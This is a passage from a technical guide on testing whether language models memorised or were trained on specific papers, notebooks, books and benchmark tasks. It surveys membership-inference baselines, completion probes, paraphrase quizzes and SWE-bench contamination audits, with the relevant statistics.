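
New papers use terms and cite work that don't appear in the model's training data, which can make them harder to predict. A model may also have been trained on hundreds of later papers that describe an influential paper from 2019, so it could predict much of that paper even if the paper itself wasn't in its training data. The training data has no such descriptions of a paper published after the cutoff. Old Kaggle notebooks are also easier to predict if later competitors adopted their methods and variable names.

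Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that such differences can be very misleading. They tried to identify members from the texts alone, without using any model trained on them. On eight published sets of members and non-members, these blind baselines did better than the best reported detector.

In one test, Das and colleagues recreated the arXiv comparison from *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* The members were papers from before March 2023, and the non-members were papers from that month. Das and colleagues extracted the years from each paper's citation labels and flagged the paper as a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule found 10.6% of the members with no false positives. The original detector had found 5.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

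The words that appear in papers can change noticeably within a month. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a label in the template for a computer vision conference. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, and the conference's deadline was 8 March.

Formatting can also reveal which texts are members. In a set of old books from Project Gutenberg, members and non-members had similar publication dates, but the website had added them at different times. Its standard preface had changed in the meantime. For example, a web link in the preface ended in `.htm` in older files and `.html` in newer ones. A blind baseline that used such details found 55.1% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 18.8% for the best detector. Changes in how Kaggle exports notebooks could cause the same problem.

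### The bag-of-words test

The most general blind baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in each document and ignores their order. The auditor trains it on 80% of the documents to separate members from non-members, then tests it on the other 20%. An AUC near 0.5 means word counts do not distinguish the groups. A higher AUC means a membership detector could succeed by using differences between the groups' texts, even if the language model memorized nothing.

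In *SoK*, Meeus and colleagues applied this test to sets that other researchers had used to evaluate detectors. They also tested random splits, in which the documents for the training data had been chosen at random.

| Documents | How members and non-members differ | Bag-of-words AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on events | Years apart | 0.99 |
| arXiv papers | Before and after the cutoff | 0.69 |
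| arXiv abstracts | Before and after early 2024 | 0.60 |
| arXiv papers | February and March 2023 | 0.53 |
| arXiv papers | Random split | 0.50 |
| GitHub code | Random split | 0.51 |
| GitHub code | Random split, then removal of non-members with over 80% overlap in 13-grams | 0.68 |
| GitHub code | Random split, then removal of non-members with over 20% overlap in 7-grams | 0.86 |

Abstracts rarely contain dates, but words such as "training" and "github" still helped to separate older abstracts from newer ones. Deleting the years from a paper therefore doesn't remove every clue to its date.

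Meeus and colleagues argue that tests on such mismatched documents cannot show whether a detector works. At least ten new methods had relied on such tests in about a year. When they tested eleven detectors on Pythia with randomly split documents, the AUCs were all between 0.47 and 0.54. The low AUCs may partly reflect text that members and non-members share, since a non-member that repeats much of the training data contains text the model was trained on. An earlier study found that GitHub non-members shared an average of 76.9% of their 7-grams with members.

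Most ordinary code overlaps with other code, so removing the overlapping non-members leaves only unusual files, as the last two rows of the table show. An auditor would make the same mistake by choosing only comparison notebooks without familiar imports and loops. Keeping ordinary notebooks and masking their boilerplate is better.

### Finding better matches

For a paper from just before the training cutoff, the best comparison documents are papers in the same field from just after it. This requires knowing the cutoff, which may be well before the model's release. Matching by month reduced the bag-of-words AUC for arXiv papers from 0.69 to 0.53, so the two groups were similar on average, but Das and colleagues could still identify a few members from rare words. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their blind baseline found 2.7% of members, slightly more than the best detector's 2.5%.

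For older documents, the auditor needs texts from the same period that were not in the training data. These can be private notebooks, unpublished drafts, or documents that the developer of an open corpus left out, which Shi and colleagues used for OLMo-Detect. The average dates of their included and excluded academic papers were only a day apart. They also matched the two groups' vocabulary by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much token frequencies differ on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.10 for academic papers.

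An auditor with a smaller budget can match documents by hand. Matched papers should have the same field, length and type, such as a new method or a survey. Matched notebooks should have the same kind of data and use the same libraries, preferably in similar versions. All documents should be converted to text in the same way. The auditor can then mask years, citation labels and page templates, and use the bag-of-words test to look for remaining differences.

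That test needs enough documents to be informative. With 20 in each test group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.09, so a result of 0.50 could occur even if the groups differ substantially. With 200 in each group, the standard error is about 0.03. An auditor investigating one notebook can run the test on a larger pool of notebooks from the same two periods before choosing the closest matches.

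If the classifier still does better than chance, the auditor should report its AUC next to the detector's. A detector that does no better than this blind baseline provides no evidence of exposure. Meeus and colleagues point out that beating a baseline with an AUC close to 1 is almost impossible, even if the model has memorized the documents. In that case the auditor needs different comparison documents. Neither a better detector nor a later correction would solve the problem, as OLMo-Detect's mismatched version showed.

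## Asking a model to continue a paper or notebook word for word

In a completion probe, an auditor gives a model the start of a passage and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. The probe requires only text output, and anyone can read a long match and judge how guessable it was. The result depends on which passages the auditor picks, how much of each the prompt includes and how many attempts the model gets.

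### Choosing passages and lengths

Models can continue boilerplate correctly without having memorized it, so the best passages contain details that a model could not work out, such as the four tuned cut-offs in the invented APTOS notebook. The auditor should pick the passages before running the model. The prefix, the part the model receives, should end just before the distinctive details, at `best = [` in the notebook.

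Researchers often use a 50-token prefix and compare the next 50 tokens. A longer prefix tends to bring out more memorized text, but it may also contain the answer. Many papers give their main result in the abstract and again in a table, so a model given the abstract can copy the number into the table. Researchers can catch this by searching the prefix for the answer before running the probe.

Short continuations are easier to match without memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the training matches would be expected without memorization. When the continuation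 was 50 tokens long, the model matched 0.74% of the training passages and only one later passage, which contained older text from the training data.

A 50-token match is therefore much better evidence, but requiring one would miss a model that has memorized only a validation score or a line of settings. The auditor can accept a short match for details like these if they are hard to guess.

### Scoring the continuation

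Exact match is the strictest score, and a continuation fails it if even one quotation mark differs. Edit distance is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the continuation into the original. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. The longest common run is the largest number of consecutive tokens that the two texts share.

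The table shows scores for three possible continuations of the APTOS notebook. The original continuation has 50 tokens. The first 19 are the cut-offs and their closing bracket, and the rest are boilerplate.

| Continuation | Exact match | Edit similarity | Longest common run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One different quotation mark, at token 20 | No | 98% | 30 |
| Wrong decimals in all four cut-offs, everything else right | No | 92% | 32 |
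| Correct cut-offs, followed by different code | No | 38% | 19 |

Edit similarity and the longest run both rank the second continuation above the third. But any competent model could have written the second, while the third contains four values that are almost impossible to guess. An auditor should therefore score the distinctive tokens separately and use whole-passage scores mainly to find continuations worth reading.

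Approximate scores also need a baseline, because a model can score well above zero on text it was not trained on. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) tested the smallest GPT-2 model on passages from the Pile, a corpus it had not been trained on. The model reproduced only 0.1% of the passages exactly, but averaged 0.33 out of 1 on BLEU-4, a score based on short runs of shared words.

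### One attempt or many

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same continuation. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and repeated attempts can differ. The chance that one sample reproduces a passage is the product of its token probabilities:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

Here L is the length of the continuation in tokens.

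Greedy decoding and random sampling can give very different results. If the model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, but a random sample does so only 0.5% of the time. If it gives 49 of the tokens a probability of 1 and the remaining token 0.4, with the other 0.6 on a single wrong token, greedy decoding always fails, but 40% of random samples succeed.

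The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a probability p = 0.01 of reproducing a passage in each sample, the chance that at least one of n = 100 samples reproduces it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 samples. A single greedy attempt gives only a yes or no, and it can miss a passage that a user would probably obtain by trying repeatedly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore proposes reporting the number of attempts together with the chance that they extract the passage.

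An auditor with access to token probabilities can calculate p, the probability that the model reproduces the true continuation word for word, without drawing any samples. The auditor runs the model once on the prefix and the true continuation, then multiplies the probabilities of the continuation's tokens. An auditor who sees only text has to estimate p by sampling. If none of 100 samples matches, p could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

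Repeated sampling also makes lucky guesses more likely. If a model has learned the usual range of scores in a competition and has a 1% chance per sample of guessing the last two digits of the winning score, it has a 63% chance of producing that score at least once in 100 samples. A report that a model produced a number is therefore little evidence of memorization without the number of attempts.

### How high a probability counts as memorization

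The auditor can judge p by running the same probe on comparison documents. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn this into a formal test. With N comparison passages, the test gives the suspect passage a p-value of

(1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose an auditor takes one passage from each of 99 notebooks that the model cannot have seen. If the model assigns all of them a lower probability than the suspect passage, the p-value is 1/100. An auditor who flags passages only at that level will wrongly flag at most 1% of unseen passages on average. With 19 comparison passages, the p-value cannot fall below 5%. Testing ten passages from the suspect notebook at the 1% level raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 10%, so an auditor who plans to test many passages needs more comparison documents.

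Comparing results on training and non-training passages also reveals when a prompt contains the answer. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat text already in the prompt, it reproduced both kinds of passage at equal rates. An auditor who tried only the training passages might have counted the copies as memorization.

Many extraction studies don't compare their results with results on text the model could not have seen in training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes one of them for reporting how much of various books it extracted without running the same procedure on books published after the models' training.

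### Two hundred books

The best evidence on how much memorization of one long work can vary comes from books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection known to have been in the training data of the Llama and Pythia models.

The researchers took a 100-token window at the start of each book, used the first 50 tokens as the prefix and calculated the probability that the model would continue with the other 50. They then moved the window forward ten characters at a time and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted continuation.

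By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The next table uses a stricter threshold of 1% and compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey. Both books were in the training data of all three models.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

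Averages don't show this variation. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%. Models of similar size also differed on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B, though the last two may not have trained on the whole book.

Longer prefixes greatly increased coverage for some books. With Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For a novel published after the model's cutoff, the same procedure extracted only the copyright notice and popular quotations, however long the prefix was, so better guessing from longer prefixes is unlikely to explain the extra coverage of *Beloved*.

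High coverage means a model can continue many separate passages when given the true opening of each, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can recite the whole work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did get Llama 3.1 70B to recite nearly all of a book. They gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the opening of *Harry Potter*, and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step, and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1. Ma, Domingo and colleagues, in *Memorization*, similarly reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens with Llama 3 70B models. They also found that more popular books were easier to extract.

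### From books to papers

The sliding window suits papers and notebooks as well as novels, and because memorization varies between works, it makes sense to test each document separately. A model could have a low average across arXiv papers and still have memorized nearly all of a famous one, and a result for one model would be weak evidence about another.

The coverage figures do not apply to papers, because *Harry Potter* is one of the most widely copied and quoted modern books, while an ordinary paper may exist in a handful of copies. The 0.1% threshold is also specific to books. Methods sections are more formulaic than novels, so an auditor would have to check whether unseen text from recent papers ever reaches that probability. As with probability scores, the auditor should try both the LaTeX and PDF versions of a paper.

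Citation counts may help an auditor decide which papers to test. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model recalled bibliographic details more accurately for papers with more citations, and nearly word for word for those with more than about 1,200. But every citing paper repeats a paper's title and authors in its reference list without reproducing its method section, so a paper probably has to be far better known for a model to recall its full text.

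Few studies have measured memorization of arXiv papers directly. *RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four large models on 20 popular papers and scored the continuations with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and runs from 0 to 1. Given only a prefix, the models averaged 0.17, ranging from 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.29 for Claude 3.7. When the prompt also described the missing passage, the average rose to 0.29.

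Duarte and colleagues take these scores as signs that the models had been exposed to the papers. Exposure is likely for popular papers anyway, but the scores are weak evidence of memorization. Two accounts of the same method will share many words in the same order, and a prompt that describes the passage makes such overlap more likely. The researchers tested books from after the models' cutoffs and found almost no matching passages, but they had no equivalent set of recent papers. The lowest scores are also hard to interpret, because chat models sometimes refuse to recite text they could reproduce.

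### Repositories and notebooks

The most detailed figures for code come from Al-Kaswan and colleagues, who took random 150-token spans from Python files that had at least five duplicates on GitHub. They gave the first 100 tokens of each span to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a code model with about 3 billion parameters, and kept 1,000 spans for which it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. They then tested other models on these spans with a prefix of only 50 tokens. The 16-billion-parameter version of CodeGen reproduced 47% of the continuations.

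The spans were all duplicated and already known to be extractable from a related model, so this figure is not an estimate of how much GitHub code the model memorized. The study also had no comparison with code written after the models were trained, so some of the matches could be code that is predictable without memorization.

The selected spans do, however, show how much the prefix can matter. CodeGen-2B-Mono completed all 1,000 from a 100-token prefix, which was the condition for selecting them, but only 30% when the first 50 tokens of the prefix were removed. A probe that starts in the middle of a notebook might therefore fail only because it leaves out the preceding cell.

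The largest model also reproduced more of the spans that were mostly stored data, such as dictionaries (69%), than of those with ordinary program logic (44%). In a competition repository, the closest equivalent to stored data is a configuration file with the winner's final settings. Such a file is a good target for a probe because its values are also harder to guess than a training loop.

Neither Al-Kaswan and colleagues nor Duarte and colleagues tested Kaggle notebooks. Popular notebooks have many forks, as the GitHub files do, but extraction rates for notebooks could be quite different.

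### Rows of a dataset

In a test by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4's base model continued the first rows of Kaggle's Titanic data. It may have memorized only those rows, because many notebooks display the first rows of a dataset. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) introduces four tests that help to distinguish this from memorization of the whole file.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must supply |
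|---|---|---|
| Header | The first rows of the file | The next rows |
| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random position | The next row |
| Feature completion | A random row with one highly distinctive value missing | That value |
| First token | Consecutive rows from a random position | The first token of the next row |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the first three tests on Titanic, so they had memorized rows from throughout the file. They passed only the header test on Adult, a popular set of census records, and failed every test on Spaceship Titanic, which Kaggle released in 2022, after the models' training data ended. Four of five open models clearly continued Titanic's opening rows, but only Gemma 2 27B clearly completed rows from elsewhere in the file.

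Bordt and colleagues consider a pass definitive evidence of memorization, though not necessarily of the whole dataset. They consider a failure weak evidence against memorization, because a model may have memorized rows that no prompt brings out.

The answers are the values that matter most in a benchmark such as MLE-bench, and they are often easy to guess. In a competition like APTOS, a model with no information about an image has at least a one-in-five chance of guessing the right grade. An auditor could give the model only the image IDs and compare its accuracy with the accuracy it would get by always choosing the most common grade. If half the images have that grade, a model that has memorized no answers would get 65 or more out of 100 right in only about 2 of every 1,000 tests.

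Memorized rows can raise scores when a model makes the predictions itself. Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict one column of a table from the others. Small changes to the numbers and other reformatting lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points on memorized datasets and had no effect on new ones. MLE-bench forbids agents from writing predictions from their own knowledge and requires them to use a separate model. Memorized answers should therefore matter less there if agents follow the rule.

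### Completing a text that was not in the training data

A model can complete a passage word for word even if the training data does not contain that exact passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens and found about 152,000 passages it could complete, producing the second 25 tokens when given the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

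Near-duplicates in the remaining data explain most of these completions. The researchers searched that data for a random sample of the passages and found a near-duplicate of every one. When they deleted any text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the proportion of passages that the new model completed fell to about 1%, and more of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively composed the missing text.

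The 40% figure is probably too high for the kind of passage an auditor would choose. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found that many of the passages the model completed were licences and other boilerplate. Such text has many near-duplicates, which stay in the training data when the exact copies are deleted.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that a near-duplicate gives the model the same content, so the experiment does not make extraction unreliable as evidence of memorization. Their objection is fair if training on a near copy counts as exposure. A completion, like a high probability score, usually doesn't show which copy the model trained on. But if the original notebook contains a typo that the forks corrected, the auditor can check whether the model reproduces the typo.

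A model may also memorize a text after seeing only damaged copies of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues fine-tuned models on many versions of a recent text, each with some tokens replaced by random ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could recite one of the texts after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random. Badly converted PDFs of the same paper might have a similar effect, although the experiment used up to 2,000 versions of each text and few papers have that many.

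### When a probe fails

Some models trained on the novel *Sandman Slim* could reproduce almost none of it. Probes would have failed on nearly every page, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a document was not in the training data. The same is probably true of most papers, which have far fewer copies than a popular novel.

A model may also have memorized a passage and still have almost no chance of producing it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code* and on a later book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. After removing older quotations from the later book, they counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized if the model assigned it a higher probability than any remaining passage in the later book. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an auditor with 100,000 samples per passage could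 expect to obtain only 12.3% of the book exactly, or at least 18.7% if up to five token edits were allowed.

The thresholds for the books in this study were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even at the upper end, a 95% chance of reproducing a passage would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Each threshold comes from a single comparison book, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large for more sampling to close. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a way to look for near-exact copies with less computation, by searching among the most probable continuations instead of drawing them at random.

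An auditor who can see token probabilities should calculate the probability of the true continuation, even if every generated continuation is wrong. With text output alone, it makes sense to try longer prefixes, other versions of the document and passages from different parts of it before recording a failure. The record should give the prefix and continuation lengths, the decoding settings and the number of samples, because a model that fails one greedy attempt with a 50-token prefix may succeed with an 800-token one.

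## Testing models that return only text

When a service hides token probabilities and a model cannot recite a document, an auditor can still look for weaker signs that the model was trained on it, such as a tendency to choose the document's original wording or better recall when the prompt names the source. These tests also need a baseline from documents or tasks that were not in the training data.

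### Picking the original from paraphrases

A model may be able to identify a passage it was trained on even when it cannot reproduce it. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with multiple-choice questions. It takes passages of about 128 tokens from each document and uses Claude 2 to write three paraphrases of each. The audited model must then pick the original from the four versions. Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so *DE-COP* repeats each question with the options in all 24 orders.

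A model that guesses scores 25%. A better baseline is the model's average score on documents from after its training cutoff, because a model can sometimes tell an original from its paraphrases without having seen it before. Ten people who took the test on book passages averaged 34%, and they did better on new books than on old ones. The models did better on old books, and probably not because the questions about them were easier.

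On 50 arXiv papers, half from 2023 and half from before 2022, the AUC was 0.91 for Claude 2.1, 0.74 for Mixtral and 0.73 for Llama 2 70B. The difference in dates could account for part of these scores, and the human test covered only books. Claude 2.1 may also have had an advantage because its predecessor wrote the paraphrases. On books, its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.88 when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead. Using a paraphrasing model from a different developer is therefore safer.

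*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that DE-COP did much worse on other material than on books. Its AUC was between 0.68 and 0.85 on books with three versions of GPT-3.5, but between 0.43 and 0.56 on Wikipedia articles and fine-tuning data. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues suggest that weaker models are bad at answering DE-COP's questions, but its AUC on Wikipedia was no higher than 0.56 with GPT-4 either.

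In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) make smaller changes, using GPT-4 to replace some words in each item with synonyms. The audited model can also answer "none of the provided options". To measure position bias, they first give the model a quiz with four rewrites of each item and no original. They then put the originals in turn in each position the model chose less than 20% of the time, and use the highest resulting score.

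In one test, GPT-4 took the quiz on 100 items from AG News, a set of news articles. Without the originals, it chose option A 29 times, "none" 71 times and option B never. With the originals at B, it chose B 88 times. With new rewrites at B, it never did. The chance level for that position was therefore close to zero, although random guessing among five options would give 20%. For positions that the model sometimes chooses anyway, Golchin and Surdeanu calculate a lower estimate of contamination:

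lower estimate = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of originals the model picks, and c is how often it picks the same position when no original is there. If p is 60% and c is 10%, the lower estimate is 56%.

The strongest evidence for the quiz comes from fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 examples from datasets released after the models' training cutoffs. The quiz flagged 70% to 87% of the examples in the fine-tuning data. When none of the quiz items were in that data, it flagged 2% to 5%. But recent fine-tuning on a small dataset probably leaves a much clearer trace than one web page among trillions of tokens. This check did not include GPT-4. For that model, the quiz flagged about 56% of the programming problems in HumanEval, while OpenAI had reported an overlap of about 25%. OpenAI's search may have missed copies, or GPT-4 may have distinguished the originals from the rewrites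 because it had generated the rewrites.

The quality of the rewrites also affects the results. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used a similar quiz in many languages and got very different results for the same dataset, perhaps because models write poor rewrites in some languages. If a Kaggle winner writes in rough English and the paraphrases are polished, even a model that had never seen the original could spot it. The comparison posts should therefore be in similar English and go through the same paraphrasing model. With code, the original may stand out because its variable names are more conventional than the replacements.

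A large number of answers can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In DE-COP, ten passages from a winning post give 240 answers, but the 24 answers about each passage are closely related. If accuracy varies between passages with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error for ten passages is 9.5 points, so a score of 40% is not clearly above a baseline of 25%.

### Naming the source

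Another test gives the model the start of a text twice, once with the name of its source and once without. A model that memorized the text along with its source may complete it more accurately when the prompt includes the name.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, took ten items from a dataset and cut off the end of each. One prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact ending, while the other asked only for a suitable ending. They flagged the dataset if the first prompt produced endings that were, on average, significantly closer to the original. A second rule flagged it if GPT-4 judged at least one of the ten endings an exact match, or at least two near-exact. The second rule agreed with human experts' labels in 92% to 100% of cases, but those labels were judgements, not a record of the training data.

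This test has no fixed chance level, and the prompt without the source name is an imperfect control because it differs in more than the name. In one example, a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it waited at the top." Given the dataset's name, GPT-4 produced the exact next sentence, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence with a similar meaning. But anyone could produce the exact sentence by replacing "it" with "the cat", and only the prompt with the name asked for an exact match. A fairer control would keep the same wording but name a false source, such as a different image competition for the APTOS notebook.

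The test also misses many examples that a model has seen. On the models that Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned for their quiz, completions with a named source identified at most 1% of the examples. Even with token probabilities, the best method that Shi and colleagues tried on OLMo-Detect had an average score of only 0.68. Neither a quiz nor a completion with a named source is therefore likely to show whether a model has seen a particular document.

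### Overlap across many samples

Continuations from a completion probe can provide evidence of exposure under a more lenient score, even if none is close to the original.

Hallinan and colleagues give the model the first half of a text and sample 50 continuations, or 100 for books, at a temperature near 1, which keeps the samples varied. For each sample, they calculate

coverage = tokens of the true ending that lie in a shared run of at least L tokens / all tokens of the true ending

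Suppose the true ending has 200 tokens and the minimum run length L is 5. A sample that shares runs of 12, 8 and 4 tokens with the ending has a coverage of 20/200, or 10%, because the 4-token run is too short to count. The document's score can be the highest coverage among the samples. Like other approximate scores, it means little without scores for similar unseen documents to compare it with.

The choice of comparison documents greatly affects the results. With Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after March 2024 as non-members, the AUC for GPT-4 was 0.84. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles, it fell to 0.57. The first figure probably reflects differences in subject and date as well as membership. The second test may be too hard, though, since a model trained on the old version of an article could also produce text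 that resembles the new one.

The method did better on fine-tuning data, with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.85 for the TÜLU models. The non-members came from datasets that TÜLU's developers chose not to use, so differences in style may have contributed to the higher AUCs.

### Rare words in a repository

For a code repository, an auditor can test many short details instead of a few long passages. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for snippets that recur within a repository and contain a word rare in other code. It cuts each snippet just before that word and asks the audited model for many continuations. The snippet counts as a hit if any continuation contains the word. The method gives more weight to words that a small reference model predicts poorly.

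If the hit rate on unseen repositories is P₀, the chance of at least k hits in n snippets without exposure is

p-value = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i snippets from n. With P₀ = 10%, six or more hits in 20 snippets would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time. The formula assumes that the snippets are independent, so correlations within a repository make the real chance higher.

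Wu and colleagues tested the method on open code models with known training data. It almost perfectly separated the 12 Python repositories behind SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked bug-fixing tasks, from 100 newer repositories. But those 12 are popular projects, and a small Kaggle repository would be harder to detect. About 90% of the false positives came from new repositories that reused older code, a problem that would also affect forks of Kaggle solutions.

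Wu and colleagues then decide whether a particular bug fix was in the training data by checking whether it was still in the repository at the training cutoff. This second step uses the repository's public history and doesn't query the model. The two steps' combined AUC of about 0.9 is therefore evidence about exposure and doesn't show that a model memorized any of the fixes.

### Unusually uniform answers

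If a model has memorized a solution, it may give nearly the same answer every time. The CDD method uses edit distance to measure how similar a model's answers are to one another. Golchin and Surdeanu object that it flags almost everything when correct answers are short, as in classification, because the answers have little room to vary.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, applied the idea to nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each task five times in separate sessions, so it could not see its earlier attempts. The score for each task was

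0.5 × average similarity to the official fix + 0.3 × average similarity between attempts + 0.2 × (1 − standard deviation of the similarity to the official fix)

On two tasks, all five answers were identical and very close to the official fix. They took about 5 seconds each, compared with an average of 18 seconds on the tasks that Song classified as genuine reasoning.

Song reports that the score separated contaminated tasks from the rest perfectly, but this result is circular. One of the three tasks chosen as probably contaminated scored low, and Song reclassified it as genuine reasoning. Another task, chosen for its faulty tests, scored high, and Song reclassified it as contaminated. With the original labels, the contaminated task scores higher in 16 of 18 pairs, for an AUC of 0.89. That figure is very uncertain because there are only nine tasks.

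Uniform answers can also mean that a task is easy or that the prompt contains the answer. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) describes a bug report for the mathematics library SymPy that includes the exact code for the fix. A suitable control is a set of new tasks with equally short and obvious solutions. Many models might propose the same pretrained network and five-fold validation for any Kaggle image competition, so identical plans for APTOS would be weak evidence of memorization.

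### Questions that reveal the task in stages

An auditor can also ask a model directly about a task and see which correct details it adds. A detail is evidence of memorization only if the model could not have worked it out from the prompt.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked models to name the faulty file from the bug report alone. According to Song, the models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on files outside the benchmark. The 53% is a useful baseline, but it could also include some memorization, since those projects may have been in the training data too.

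OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three other models. GPT-5 had the task description, the official fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff then reviewed those cases. The published examples differ greatly in how much the prompt revealed.

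| Model | What the prompt included | Correct details in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task ID and part of the description, about avoiding a database query when the username is missing | File, class, method, and a check that also covers a missing password |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and a summary of the change, which stops an automatic data conversion | File, function, an exact code comment and the lines below it |
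| Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID | Main points of the description, and the corrected code with line numbers |

Gemini's answer is the best evidence that a model memorized a fix, because the ID reveals only the project and a number. This task was also one of Song's two tasks with identical answers, but Song's prompt included the bug report as well. The version of the report that Gemini recited contains the corrected code. If the real report does too, Song's prompt could produce identical answers without memorization.

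GPT-5.2's answer puts the new check in a different place from the official fix, although OpenAI describes it as the exact fix. GPT-5.2 put the check before a line that looks for the username under another name, while the official fix puts it after that line, so GPT-5.2's version would reject some valid logins. The extra condition about the password is some evidence of memorization, but a programmer might add it without having seen the fix.

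Claude's answer is strong evidence that it had memorized source code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the official fix deletes the comment and code that Claude recited, so both were already in Astropy before the fix. The prompt also revealed what the fix did. When Song gave this task to the later Claude Opus 4.6, its five answers differed from one another and shared little with the official fix.

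OpenAI doesn't report how often its questioning succeeded. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for a similar test. Human experts divided each bug report into pieces, from general to specific. They gave the model the task ID and a few general pieces, then revealed more each round. They checked each answer for correct details about the task that were not yet in the prompt. Each model recalled such details on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

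The 18% is more persuasive, because the 65% also includes tasks for which the model only named an affected file or function. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam's baseline suggests that models can often do that without having memorized the task. Neither OpenAI nor Chen and colleagues report asking the same questions about tasks created after the models were trained, so we don't know how often their judges would have mistaken a good guess for recall. Wu and colleagues add that a model can closely match the official fix by reasoning about the bug report, and that a model that memorized the idea of a fix may write different code.

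Repeated questioning, like repeated sampling, also allows more lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each turn, it has a 54% chance of doing so at least once in 15 independent turns. An auditor can limit this problem by writing all the prompts in advance and using the same ones for old and new tasks. The first prompt might contain only a competition's name, the second its subject and the third its full description. The auditor can then record when each correct detail first appears.

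### Disguising the task

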